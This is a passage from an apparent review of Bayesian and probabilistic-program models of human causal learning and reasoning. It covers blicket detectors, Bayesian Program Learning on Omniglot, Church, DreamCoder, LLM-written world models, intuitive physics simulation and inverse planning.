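Bayes' rule then scores each graph by how probable it makes the data, averaged over all possible causal strengths. If the two graphs are equally probable at first and every strength is equally likely, the probability of a link is 0.67 after the first two mice and over 0.999 after sixteen.

This could explain why people give a supposed cause more credit when the effect is frequent, even if the effect is equally common with and without the cause. ΔP is zero in all such cases. But if the gene is on in all sixteen mice, the probability of a link is 0.58, and if it is on in none of them, the probability is 0.10. In the first case, the gene was on in every mouse that wasn't injected, so the injection could not have raised the rate. In the second, the injection could have turned the gene on in any of the eight injected mice, but the gene stayed off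 in all of them.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum applied the method to an experiment with fifteen sets of data like these, and it ranked them almost as people had. The experimenters had asked how strong the cause was, so the method explains people's answers only if they were answering a somewhat different question. In Hattori and Oaksford's comparison, the method came fifth among 34 models with no adjustable parameters, but in Perales and Shanks's it came last, with a correlation of 0.81 with people's judgments. Griffiths and Tenenbaum raised this to 0.93 by allowing for causes that prevent an effect, but a simple rule of thumb with adjustable weights reached 0.94.

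### Where the candidate graphs come from

Two blocks and a box make three variables, and there are 25 ways to draw arrows among them without making a loop. The calculation for the blicket detector included only four of these graphs. Griffiths and Tenenbaum attribute this restriction to an intuitive theory, which generates the causal graphs that a learner will consider in roughly the way a grammar generates the possible structures of sentences.

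Their theories have three parts. The first lists the kinds of objects, such as detectors and blocks, some of which are blickets. The second gives the plausible causal relations. For example, a block can set off a detector, but a detector can't make an experimenter put a block on it. The third gives the form of each relation, such as the rule that any one blicket is enough to set off a detector. To generate a causal graph, one samples the objects from the first part, the arrows from the second and the probabilities from the third. The probability of generating a particular graph is its prior.

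The third part matters a lot when there is little evidence. In the first task above, A lit the box, B didn't, and the two together lit it twice. With a prior of 1/3 and a detector that errs a tenth of the time, the probability of being a blicket under the theory is 0.99 for A and 0.07 for B. If the learner assumes only that blocks might affect the box in some way, the figures are 0.54 and 0.27, so the four trials have taught it very little. Similarly, one flip of a switch convinces people but one headache that goes away after a pill does not, because they expect switches to work every time and pills to work only sometimes.

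The form can also be wrong. If blickets always light the box, no graph allows a block to light it on only two of three tries, as B did in the second task. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had to add detector errors to the theory to account for those trials.

### Learning the theory

Griffiths and Tenenbaum expect people to learn nearly all of the knowledge in such theories from earlier experience with other causal systems. A hierarchical Bayesian model shows how that could work. Like the formula of Ying and colleagues, it has layers, with the graph at the bottom and the theory above it. The learner revises both from the same data.

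Suppose a learner doesn't know whether a machine needs one blicket or two to light up. Each block again has a prior probability of 1/3 of being a blicket. Blocks A, B and C each fail alone, but all three together light the machine. This could not happen if one blicket were enough, so the machine must need two. The learner is now certain of the rule, but each block has a probability of 5/7, or about 0.71, of being a blicket.

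Next, two new blocks light a new machine. If the learner expects it to follow the same rule, both blocks must be blickets. Someone who assumed that one blicket was enough would give each block only a 0.6 probability of being a blicket. So a learner can learn a general principle before the particular facts, and then use it to learn other facts faster.

*How to Grow a Mind*, the 2011 article by Tenenbaum, Kemp and colleagues, describes a larger simulation of this kind. Six diseases cause ten symptoms, and the learner sees only which of the sixteen conditions each patient has. It isn't told that there are two kinds of condition. A learner with no higher level needs about 1,000 patients to recover the causal links perfectly, while one with a higher level recovers them almost perfectly from 80. From just 20 patients, the learner with a higher level can sort the conditions into two classes and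 learn that links run from one class to the other, though it is still unsure which disease causes which symptom.

The article describes a program by Kemp and Tenenbaum that uses the same approach to find which form of structure suits a domain, such as a tree, a chain or a ring. Each form has a rule for growing a graph by splitting one point into two, and the program searches for the form and graph that together best explain the data. A graph explains the data well if things that are close together in it have similar features. The program produced a tree from the features of animals, a left-to-right line from the votes of US Supreme Court judges, and a ring from people's judgements of how similar colours are. None of these is a causal model by itself, since a judge's place on the line doesn't cause the neighbouring judge's vote.

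In another simulation, Tenenbaum and colleagues apply the idea to causality itself. The highest level contains possible laws, written in formal logic, about what causal relations are like and how interventions reveal their direction. Given events from several separate systems, the learner quickly identifies the correct laws and uses them to work out the causes in each system. This shows that an ideal learner could acquire the notion of intervention from evidence, but not that children do.

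These learners still have a good deal built in. The learner with the new machine already had both rules in mind and only had to choose between them, and the program that finds trees and rings can't discover a form that is missing from its list. The learner of causality starts with a logical language for writing its laws and with features that may mark an event as an intervention. All of these learners receive their data already divided into blocks, patients or animals. They also need a way to search for hypotheses, because Bayes' rule only scores them. Ten blocks allow 1,024 combinations of blickets under a single rule, and there are far more possibilities if the rule is unknown too.

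## Learning as writing programs

A learner who wants to know which of two blocks are blickets can consider all four possibilities, but nobody can consider every letter that an unfamiliar alphabet might contain, or every reason why the favourites might lose a boat race. Many cognitive scientists who hold the strong view therefore treat hypotheses as programs. A programming language has a modest number of basic commands that combine into an unlimited number of programs, so a learner with such a language can reach hypotheses that nobody listed in advance.

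These are probabilistic programs, which make random choices as they run, so each run can produce a different sample. On this view, a concept is a program that generates examples of that concept. Learning the concept means searching for a program that could plausibly have produced the examples seen so far, using Bayes' rule to score the candidates.

### Bayesian Program Learning

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) presents Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), a method that represents each handwritten character as a small program for drawing it. The paper's dataset, Omniglot, contains 1,623 characters from 50 real and invented alphabets. People drew the characters on a computer, and the dataset records their pen movements as well as the finished images.

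To create a new character, BPL first picks the number of strokes. A stroke is everything the pen draws between touching the paper and leaving it. BPL then picks how many sub-strokes each stroke has. These are simpler movements separated by brief pauses, and they come from a library of 1,250 basic movements. Each choice depends on the movement before it, so some combinations, such as right angles, can be more common than others. Every movement is a smooth curve defined by five control points, and BPL samples their exact positions and the curve's size.

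BPL also picks how each stroke relates to the earlier ones. A stroke can start at the beginning of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or at an independent position. Starting along an earlier stroke is the most common relation, with a probability of 50 per cent. In a capital T, for example, the vertical stroke starts along the horizontal one.

The result is a character type, such as the letter T in general. To produce a token, one particular T, BPL runs the program with noise. To imitate variation in handwriting, it slightly moves the control points and the place where the second stroke meets the first. Then it resizes and shifts the whole drawing and lays ink along the pen's path, producing a 105-by-105 image of black and white pixels.

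If ψ stands for the type, θ for the details of one token and I for its image, the probability of a type together with M tokens and their images is

P(ψ, θ₁, …, θ_M, I₁, …, I_M) = P(ψ) × ∏ P(θₘ | ψ) × P(Iₘ | θₘ)

The product runs over the M tokens. The probability of the type is itself a product, over its k strokes S and their relations R:

P(ψ) = P(k) × ∏ P(Sᵢ) × P(Rᵢ | S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁)

As in the weather model, there is one factor for each variable given its causes. All the tokens share the same ψ, but each has its own θ, so two people's Ts look alike without being identical.

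To recognise a character, BPL has to work backwards from an image to a program. There are too many possible programs to check them all, so it uses the image to suggest candidates. It thins the ink to lines one pixel wide, marks the ends and forks, and simulates a pen taking random walks along the lines, each lasting until the pen has covered every line. The walks favour smooth continuations over sharp turns and penalise lifting the pen. After at most 150 walks, BPL divides the strokes into sub-strokes, scores the candidates and adjusts the best ones to fit the original image. For a classification task, it keeps five programs, each weighted by its probability. It then checks whether any of them can also explain a second image, changing only the details that normally vary from one drawing to the next.

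Several programs can fit a finished image equally well, because the image doesn't show which stroke came first or which way the pen moved. In the same way, two causal models fitted every reading of the barometer. BPL chooses between the programs using what it learned from recordings of people drawing, such as their habit of starting near the top left. When the researchers removed most of this knowledge, the natural way of drawing a plus sign was no more probable in advance than some very odd ones.

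### How it compared with people

In the main test, forty people each saw one image of a new character and had to find the same character, drawn by somebody else, among twenty characters from the same alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95 per cent of the time. People were wrong 4.5 per cent of the time and BPL 3.3 per cent. The difference doesn't show that BPL was better than people, because they answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy.

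The researchers had first trained BPL and several neural networks on 964 characters from 30 other alphabets. They then retrained some of these models on two smaller sets of five alphabets each, which is closer to the number most readers know.

| System | Errors after 30 alphabets | Errors after 5 alphabets (two sets) |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| Siamese network, trained to judge whether two images match | 8.0% | not reported |
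| Standard image-recognition network | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |
| Hierarchical deep model, a generative network | 34.8% | not reported |

BPL's accuracy also depended on its parts. The error rate was 14.0 per cent for a version that had to draw each character as one continuous curve, and 11.0 per cent for one that expected three times the normal variation between drawings.

Classification was one of five tasks. For the other four, Lake and colleagues used what they called visual Turing tests, in which judges saw drawings by people and by BPL and had to pick out the machine's. A score of 50 per cent means the judges did no better than guessing. The researchers redrew the people's pen strokes with the same ink as BPL's, so the judges couldn't use the ink to tell the drawings apart.

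| What the judges compared | Correct, with BPL | Correct, with part of BPL disabled |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of a given character | 52% | 80% with too much variation, 65% with one continuous curve |
| Films of a character being drawn | 59% | 71% with random stroke order and direction |
| New characters for an unfamiliar alphabet | 49% | 69% without learned drawing habits |
| New characters of any kind | 51% | 68% with one continuous curve, 64% without learned drawing habits |

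These scores are impressive, but the average of 49 per cent is a little misleading. Of the 35 judges in that test, eight did reliably better than chance and ten did reliably worse. A judge who is reliably wrong can tell the two kinds of drawings apart but mislabels them, so about half of the judges probably noticed some difference. The films were the hardest test for BPL and the most direct test of whether it had the causes right.

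BPL's designers supplied much of its causal knowledge. They specified that characters consist of strokes and sub-strokes, that there are four ways to attach a stroke, and that ink follows the pen. BPL learned the library of movements, the usual numbers of strokes, the common starting positions and the normal amount of variation. It learned many of these from recordings of pen movements, while the networks had only the images. The comparison therefore shows how useful the right causal structure is to a learner that has it, but provides little evidence about how a learner could acquire it. Lake and colleagues acknowledged that the causal representations were "prewired" and suggested that a deeper hierarchical model might learn them. They also noted that BPL captures less of a character's structure than people do, since it does not explicitly represent symmetry, parallel lines or the optional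 crossbar on a 7.

### Omniglot since 2015

Omniglot became a standard test for networks that learn from few examples. Three years later, *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed the results and argued that much of the apparent progress came from making the task easier. Many researchers used characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart than characters from the same alphabet. They also trained on more alphabets and quadrupled the number of characters by rotating each one. The prototypical network, a popular method, had an error rate of 4.0 per cent under these conditions. When Lake and colleagues retrained it for the original test, its error rate was 13.7 per cent, and about 30 per cent when it was trained on five alphabets.

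The best network under the original conditions had an error rate of 7.3 per cent. Another reached 1.5 per cent on characters from a single alphabet, better than both BPL and the human participants, but its training included rotated characters and distorted images. Lake and colleagues object to the extra characters because most people know only one or a few alphabets. They are right about that, but people have also spent years looking at and drawing other things. BPL didn't have that experience either, but its designers built in knowledge about pens. It isn't obvious whether extra training data or built-in knowledge is the fairer kind of help.

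They had a stronger point about the other four tasks. No new system had attempted all five. The networks that classified characters best could only classify them, and generative networks often produced new examples with blurred strokes or with too much or too little variation.

By 2022, recent methods were almost perfect on the usual Omniglot classification test, so Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022) built a harder replacement, *OmniPrint*. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) reports the view of Omniglot's creators that networks had not reached human level on Omniglot's harder single-alphabet test without heavy use of altered training images. In 2020, Reuben Feinman and Brenden Lake built a system that keeps BPL's causal process of drawing a character step by step but uses neural networks to generate the strokes, replacing many of BPL's hand-designed probability distributions with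 learned ones. After seeing a single image of a new character, the system could use that character in four different tasks.

### Languages for any model

BPL can write a program for a character but not for a boat race, because its language describes only pen strokes. Church, which Noah Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues introduced in 2008, is a general language for probabilistic programs. It adds random choices to the programming language Scheme and can express any generative model that a computer can run. A user writes the model, enters what happened as conditions, and then queries something unknown.

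The simplest way to answer a query is rejection sampling, which means running the program many times and discarding the runs that conflict with the conditions. In the weather model, about 260 of every 1,000 runs match an observed low barometer reading, and about 152 of those have a storm. The probability of a storm is therefore about 0.58, the same as Bayes' rule gives. Intervening to force the needle down means replacing the line of the program that sets it. All 1,000 runs then have a low reading, so none are discarded, and about 240 have storms.

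A program can also create variables as needed, which is an advantage over a fixed causal graph. For example, a program about a sports tournament can add a strength variable for each player mentioned, however many there are.

In Church, people still have to write the models. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, searches for programs itself and improves the language it writes them in. It starts with basic commands and a set of problems. In its "wake" phase, it looks for programs that solve the problems, guided by a neural network that predicts which commands will be useful. In one "sleep" phase, it finds pieces that recur in its solutions and adds them to the language as new commands. In another, it trains the network, partly on problems it generates by running random programs.

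One of DreamCoder's tasks was to sort lists of numbers. It built a command for finding the largest number in a list, used that to build one for finding the second or third largest, and used that to sort. A sorting program is very long when written in the original commands but short when written with the learned ones, so the search can find it. The library of learned commands works like the upper level of a hierarchical Bayesian model, because earlier problems change which hypotheses are probable in later ones. But DreamCoder needs related problems and a sensible set of starting commands, and most of its programs are ordinary functions rather than causal models of uncertain events.

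### From a sentence to an inference

Large language models can also write programs, because they are trained on a great deal of code as well as prose. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) proposes that understanding a sentence means translating it into a probabilistic program, and uses a language model to do the translation.

Their first example is a tug-of-war tournament, which they model in Church. Each player has a strength, drawn from a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 20. Each player also has a laziness between 0 and 1, which affects how likely they are to slack off in a given match. The side that pulls harder wins.

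A friend says that Josh beat Lio and then Alex, and adds that, as a team, "Lio and Alex still could not beat Josh". Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, is given the Church program, a few sample translations and the new sentence. It translates the sentence into a condition with "not" in front of the program's "won-against" function, although the sentence contains neither "won" nor "against". Codex then turns a question about whether a newcomer, Gabe, would beat Josh into a query.

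Church then simulates 1,000 tournaments that agree with everything the friend has said. In each one, it records Josh's strength and simulates the extra match. Josh's strength averages a little under 70, and Gabe wins 23.9 per cent of the extra matches.

Now suppose the friend reports that Gabe beat Josh. If the friend also says that Josh tends to slack off, Church's estimate of Gabe's strength goes down, because Josh's laziness would explain the result. If Josh is rarely lazy, the estimate goes up. Both changes follow from a model in which strength and laziness affect how hard a player pulls, so nobody had to write a separate rule for them.

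The translation loses some meaning, such as the suggestion that Lio and Alex worked well together. Codex also has to choose numbers for vague words. It turned "pretty strong" into a strength above 60 and "real slackers" into a laziness above 0.9, which are reasonable but arbitrary choices.

Wong and colleagues use these examples to illustrate a proposal, not to test it. Earlier experiments found that people's judgements about such tournaments closely match Bayesian inference in a program of this kind. The harder question was where the program comes from when someone mentions something its author never considered.

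### Programs written for the occasion

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, had a language model write the whole program. They argue that nobody could answer a question by applying Bayes' rule to everything they know. Instead, they propose that people reason inside a small model M built for the occasion, an idea that Tenenbaum, one of the co-authors, returned to in 2026. If A is the answer, τ the task and K all of a person's knowledge, then

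P(A | τ, K) ≈ P(A | M)

In one of their cases, a commentator says that Kay beat Avery in the first match of a tug-of-war tournament but pulled a shoulder muscle, which limited Kay's pulling from then on. Llama 3.1, a 2024 language model from Meta, first translates this into a condition that Kay won the match and pulled a muscle in it. The program does not yet have a function for pulled muscles. The language model then notes in English what might matter, including that such injuries are rare and affect later matches, and lists which variables depend on which others. Finally, it writes the program, in which each player has a 5 per cent chance of pulling a muscle in any match and an injured player has 70 per cent of their usual pulling strength.

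Rejection sampling keeps only the runs in which Kay both wins and gets hurt. The method is slow for unusual events like this one because it discards, on average, at least 19 of every 20 runs. In the runs that remain, the win is still evidence that Kay is strong, but the injury reduces Kay's chances in later matches.

The researchers compared the programs' answers with people's in three experiments about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Participants read the results of a few matches, estimated qualities such as an athlete's strength or effort, and predicted new matches. In the first experiment, 78 people read a detailed description of how each sport worked. In the second, 80 people read a vague one and had to fill in the rest. In the third, 20 people read remarks by earlier participants, like the one about Kay. Llama 3.1 answered the same questions without a program, either directly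 or after reasoning in words.

In all three experiments, the programs' answers matched people's about as closely as people's answers matched each other. They were generally closer to people's answers than the language model's own were, most clearly in the third experiment, though there was little difference for biathlon. The language model's answers tended to change too much after a surprising result. When a fast athlete lost once to a slower one, the model sometimes reversed its ratings of the two, despite all the earlier results.

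These results have several limitations. People disagreed a good deal, so matching them as well as they matched each other was not a very demanding standard. The third experiment used only nine of the participants' 81 remarks and left out those about general conditions such as rain. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 programs for the other two sports as examples, and it could not handle remarks about what happened before or after a given match until they supplied functions for the order of events. Llama 3.1 is also an old model. Wong and colleagues expected better reasoning models to do better on their own and also to write better programs, but did not know which effect would be larger.

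The same division of labour can help with learning from examples. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) pair each hypothesis in English with a Python program that carries it out. A language model proposes the hypotheses, short descriptions get a higher prior, and running the code shows how well each hypothesis fits the examples. On 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers, their system, with a search budget of five proposals, predicted which rules people found hard far better than an earlier system that tried up to 500,000 programs.

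The system also makes some of the mistakes people make. Someone who learns that 30, 31 and 33 belong to a category tends to think of numbers around 30, and is slow to switch to multiples of three when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. The system shows the same effect because it keeps a limited pool of hypotheses and revises those instead of starting again. With a smaller pool, it behaves more like people distracted by a second task. In a game where players design their own experiments, extra computing power eventually made the system behave less like people. These results fit the view that minds only approximate Bayes' rule.

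### Program, network or both

Once the program about Kay exists, it meets most of the requirements of the strong view without the network. One can edit a line to predict the effect of an intervention. To answer a counterfactual question, one can keep Kay's strength and effort from a particular run, remove the injury and replay the next match. The program's random choices represent the hidden causes that a bare causal graph leaves out.

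But the program covers only one story and leaves out possibilities such as rain or a broken rope. The commentator said that the injury limited Kay's pulling, but the network supplied the estimates of how rare such injuries are and how much they weaken people. The network does more than an encyclopedia, which contains causal facts but which nobody would say has a causal model. It picks out the facts that matter to a new story and works out how they depend on each other. But Llama 3.1 was worse at reasoning from such facts than at retrieving them. In this case the network and the program together have a better claim to a causal model than either has alone. A stronger network might do the program's work internally, and these experiments can't rule that out.

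The pair discards each program after its story, and neither the network nor the programming language changes, so nothing learned about one tournament helps with the next. Wong and colleagues want future versions to save useful concepts, as DreamCoder does. Other researchers have built systems that revise their programs while playing unfamiliar games.

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about concluding that people have programs in their heads just because programs predict their answers well. The study looked at wrong answers to ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver has to infer a rule for transforming coloured grids. A language model edited a correct program for each puzzle until its output matched a person's wrong answer. This worked for 49 per cent of the 7,402 wrong answers tried,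 usually with changes to only a few lines. The edited programs suggested that people often settle for rules that are too simple.

The method worked about equally well on the mistakes of neural reasoning models, which were not built from such programs. A program can therefore describe the rule behind an answer even if the system that gave the answer contains nothing like a program. LeGris and colleagues claim only that their programs may capture the rule a person applied, not how the person inferred it.

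## Predicting objects and people by simulation

People can tell at a glance that a stack of dishes is about to fall. They can also watch a man open a door, look inside and turn round, and guess that he didn't find what he wanted. Psychologists who hold the strong view explain both abilities with generative models. These are much like the tug-of-war programs, but they apply the same knowledge of physics or of people across many situations. Intuitive physics and intuitive psychology are the two intuitive theories that these psychologists have modelled most closely.

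### The intuitive physics engine

Video games use a physics engine to move objects convincingly without long calculations. This software stores the shape, weight, position and speed of every object and repeatedly works out where each will be a fraction of a second later. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, propose that people have a similar "intuitive physics engine". They trace the idea to Craik's mental model of a bridge.

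Their model starts with a noisy estimate of the scene. People can't see exactly where every block in a tower is, so the model shifts each block by a small random amount, typically about a fifth of the length of its shorter side. It also adds a random force about as strong as a light tap, to allow for a breeze or a vibration. An ordinary physics engine then simulates what happens to this version of the tower. The model repeats the process with new shifts and forces, and bases its answer on all the results.

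Suppose the simulation runs ten times on a tower of ten blocks. The whole tower collapses in four runs, the top five blocks fall in three, and nothing moves in the other three. Something falls in 7 of the 10 runs, so the chance of a fall is about 0.7. On average, 5.5 blocks fall, a proportion of 0.55. Battaglia and colleagues used this average proportion to predict how strongly people would expect a tower to fall. The same runs can also be used to make other predictions, such as which way the tower is likely to fall, based on the average final position of the fallen blocks.

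The noise explains why a pile of carefully balanced stones looks impossible. The pile does stand, but almost any arrangement close to it would collapse, so nearly every run of the model ends in a fall.

### Towers and tables

In the first experiment, thirteen people saw sixty towers of ten blocks, six times each, and rated whether each would fall. Their average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the model's predictions. Without the noise, the physics engine predicts what would actually happen to each tower, and those predictions correlated with people's ratings at only 0.64. People were right just 66 per cent of the time, so the noisy model was matching many of their mistakes. People rated one delicately balanced tower among the least stable, although it would have stood.

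The participants' ratings didn't improve with practice, even though they saw what happened to each tower after rating it and could have learned useful cues from that. Ten other people who never saw the outcomes gave almost the same ratings.

Battaglia and colleagues chose the amount of noise that best fitted these ratings. They then kept the same uncertainty about the blocks' positions in four more experiments, which makes the later results more convincing.

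| What people judged | Correlation with the full model | Correlation with part of the model removed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a tower will fall | 0.92 | 0.64 without noise |
| Which way it will fall | 0.80 | 0.61 without noise |
| Whether a tower of heavy and light blocks will fall | 0.80 | 0.63 if all blocks weigh the same |
| Which way a tower of heavy and light blocks will fall | 0.78 | 0.41 if all blocks weigh the same |
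| Which colour of block will mostly fall off a bumped table | 0.89 | 0.68 without the obstacles on the table |

The heavy blocks weighed ten times as much as the light ones, and only colour distinguished them. Some towers had the same shape and differed only in which blocks were heavy. People's answers changed between these towers much as the model's did.

In the last experiment, people saw red and yellow blocks on a table and imagined somebody bumping the table hard enough to knock some blocks off. Some tables had low barriers along two edges. The task is close to a test of intervention, because the bump comes from outside the scene and people had not seen its effect on that arrangement. When an arrow showed the direction of the bump, the model's correlation with people's answers was 0.86. The correlation fell only to 0.82 when the model did not use the arrow, a difference that could have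 been due to chance, but it fell to 0.58 when the model used neither the arrow nor the barriers.

Battaglia and colleagues tested whether people could make these judgments from visible features, without simulation. Someone could judge a tower by its height, for instance, because tall towers fall more often than short ones. Combinations of features such as the number, position and height of the blocks predicted people's answers less well than simulation in every experiment, sometimes much less well. The same was true in a follow-up where all the towers were the same height.

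If people do run simulations, they probably run only a few for each judgement. The same person's ratings of a tower varied from one viewing to the next about as much as they would if each rating were based on three to seven simulations. That is usually enough to tell which outcome is more likely. For example, if a tower falls in 70 per cent of simulations, someone who runs five has an 84 per cent chance of seeing it fall in most of them.

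The model leaves out much of what people do. It starts with the true position of each block and adds noise, whereas people have to work out the positions from a picture. Its physics comes from software that engineers wrote, so the experiments don't explain how anyone learns physics. The experiments also used only solid objects, although *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* extends the approach to liquids. People make some striking mistakes about simple moving objects, but in many of the classic studies of those mistakes, the most common answers agreed with Newtonian mechanics.

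### Where the ball would have gone

In football, a defender who deflects a shot into the net has scored an own goal only if the shot was going to miss. Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *Eye-tracking causality*, propose that people judge physical causes in the same way. They imagine the scene without the possible cause and simulate what would have happened. If C is the possible cause, *e* the actual outcome, *e′* the outcome in the simulation and S what happened in the scene, the strength of the judgement should follow

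P(C caused e) = P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove C)

Suppose ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate. An observer simulates B's path without A ten times, adding a little random variation after the moment when the balls would have met. If B misses the gate in eight of the runs, the observer should be fairly confident that A caused B to go through. This resembles the procedure for counterfactuals about the barometer.

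A rival view in philosophy is that a cause is whatever transfers a physical quantity such as momentum. Someone who judged causes only by this transfer would not need to consider where B was heading before A hit it.

Gerstenberg and colleagues showed eighteen clips of colliding balls to three groups of ten people. The first group judged whether ball B would have gone through the gate without ball A, and the simulation's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.92. The second group judged whether A had caused B to go through or prevented it. The first group's answers predicted the second group's, also with a correlation of 0.92. The third group judged only how close B had come to the middle of the gate, or how badly it had missed. How narrowly B went in or missed didn't affect the second group's answers.

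The researchers also tracked people's eyes. Before the balls collided, the group judging causes made 23 per cent of their eye movements to the path B would have taken without A, though nobody had told them to think about what would have happened. The figure was 22 per cent in the group asked about that path directly, and 6 per cent in the group judging only the outcome.

A sceptic could object that looks made before the collision concern a possible future, not what would have happened instead. Gerstenberg and colleagues reply that viewers knew which question was coming, so it made sense to work out B's path early and compare it with the outcome later. A second analysis of B's whole journey found the same difference between the groups. This result was less clear-cut, because after the collision A often travelled along the path B would have taken. Among the ten people judging causes, those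 who looked at B's imagined path more often gave answers closer to the theory's predictions.

Removing a cause doesn't always change the outcome. A candidate who wins an election by a thousand votes would still have won without any particular supporter, but the supporters together caused the victory. MIT CSAIL's *A Counterfactual Simulation Model of Causal Judgment* describes an extended theory in which people consider both whether a cause affected the outcome and whether it affected how the outcome came about. Judging the second requires imagining a different change, such as moving ball A slightly instead of removing it, but the simulation uses the same physics.

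### Inverse planning

Physics is little help in guessing which way a person will walk. For that, observers have to consider what the person wants. According to Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, people expect others to choose reasonably efficient ways of reaching their goals. Planning starts with a goal and produces actions. An observer who sees the actions can use Bayes' rule to work backwards to the goal:

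P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

Suppose a woman is walking to either a bakery or a bank, with equal prior probability, and a wall with a gap in it stands in her way. Going round the end of the wall takes 10 steps to the bakery and 14 to the bank. Going through the gap takes 12 steps to the bakery and 10 to the bank. The model assumes that people usually take the cheaper route but not always:

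P(route | goal) ∝ exp(−β × steps)

A larger β means a more reliable planner. When β is 0.5, she goes round the wall with probability 0.73 if she wants the bakery and 0.12 if she wants the bank. An observer who sees her go round should therefore give the bakery a probability of 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or 0.86.

If the wall has no gap, she has to walk around it whichever place she wants to reach, so the same walk gives no information about her goal and the probability stays at 0.5. The same movements support different conclusions in the two cases because she had different options.

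Baker and colleagues tested this with films of "aliens", dots moving through simple mazes. In the first experiment, people saw part of a path and rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each of three marked places. In the second, they saw a longer path and judged where the dot had been heading at an earlier point. In the third, they saw complete journeys and predicted the dot's route from a new starting point.

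The researchers compared three versions of inverse planning with a simple rule that the dot's goal is probably whatever it has just moved towards. The three versions differed in the goals an agent could have.

| What the observer assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The agent can change its goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
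| The agent may stop somewhere on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The agent wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first two experiments, because a dot is usually moving towards its goal. It went wrong when the latest step fitted two goals but the earlier path favoured one. If a dot had gone round a wall instead of through the gap, people still rated the goal that explained the detour nearly twice as likely as the other. The rule did not account for the detour, so its ratings for the two goals were about equal.

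The version of inverse planning that allowed goals to change best explained the first two experiments, and the version that allowed stops along the way best explained the third. The researchers did not test a version that allowed both. The results are therefore better evidence that people infer goals by assuming that others act efficiently than that they consider any particular set of possible goals.

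### Beliefs, desires and costs

These models assume that the agent knows its surroundings, but people often act on false beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) removed that assumption. In one of its films, a hungry student leaves his office and can see a Korean food truck. A Mexican truck sometimes comes to campus but isn't there that day. The student walks past the Korean truck and round a building, where he sees a Lebanese truck, then goes back to the Korean one. People infer that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find it behind the building. A rule that people want what they move towards could hardly lead to that inference, since he never moved towards a Mexican truck.

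In the model, the student starts with beliefs B₀ and desires D. What he can see, V, depends on the situation S. He updates his beliefs to B₁ and then chooses an action A. An observer who sees the action can reason backwards to everything else:

P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

From right to left, the factors represent what the observer expected in advance, what the student can see, how he updates his beliefs and how he plans.

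Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such films. In a second experiment, people had to work out the locations of three hidden food carts from somebody's path. They knew which food he preferred, and that his two favourite carts might be closed. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgements.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
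| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The agent always knows the true situation | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs the agent nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from the agent's movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The movement cues predicted beliefs as well as the full model did, so only the other two columns are evidence against them. The 0.91 for desires is also a little less impressive than it looks, because the films were variations on seven basic stories, and the model predicted the differences between stories but not the small differences between films of the same story.

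The cost of walking matters because people do not always go to what they like best. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that even young children understand others as weighing rewards against costs:

utility = reward − cost

Suppose an apple is two steps away and an orange is six. A girl who walks to the orange must prefer it enough to walk at least four extra steps. If she takes the apple, she may still prefer the orange, but not enough to walk the extra distance. An observer who inferred only her goal would learn equally little about her preferences from either choice. An experimental paper with the same main title, *The naïve utility calculus*, reports that a model of this kind fits people's judgements better than simple goal inference. Rewards can also depend on other people. In *Help or Hinder* (2009), Ullman, Baker and colleagues use inverse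 planning to infer whether one agent is trying to help or obstruct another.

### One model or a list of cues

A single model of physics can answer many kinds of question. According to *When it all falls down*, the mental physics engine lets people work out which objects support which, how heavy or slippery they are, what will happen next, and what must have happened earlier, such as a ball rolling across a beach and leaving a trail. Similarly, a model of an agent can predict actions from beliefs and desires, infer beliefs and desires from actions, and even locate a hidden food cart.

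Supporters of probabilistic causal models argue that the need to refit cues for each task counts against the idea that people rely on lists of cues. Battaglia and colleagues had to fit their visible features separately to each experiment, while their physics engine needed only different inputs and a different way of reading the results. Baker and colleagues had to fit ten weights for the movement cues in their first experiment and 48 in their second. Someone who relied on cues would also need to know which ones suited a new question, and could not have learned cues for a question nobody had asked before.

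This is a good argument against short lists of cues for particular tasks, which were the only kind these experiments tested. It is weaker against the richer features that a large neural network might learn from video. It also doesn't show that people simulate events step by step. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* describes an older theory that people learn rules from experience, so someone who has seen a half-supported cup fall expects a half-supported plate to fall too. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* points out that rules could be about as flexible as simulation if they covered physical behaviour in general. People who used such rules would still have a general model of physics.

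### Theories of mind as languages

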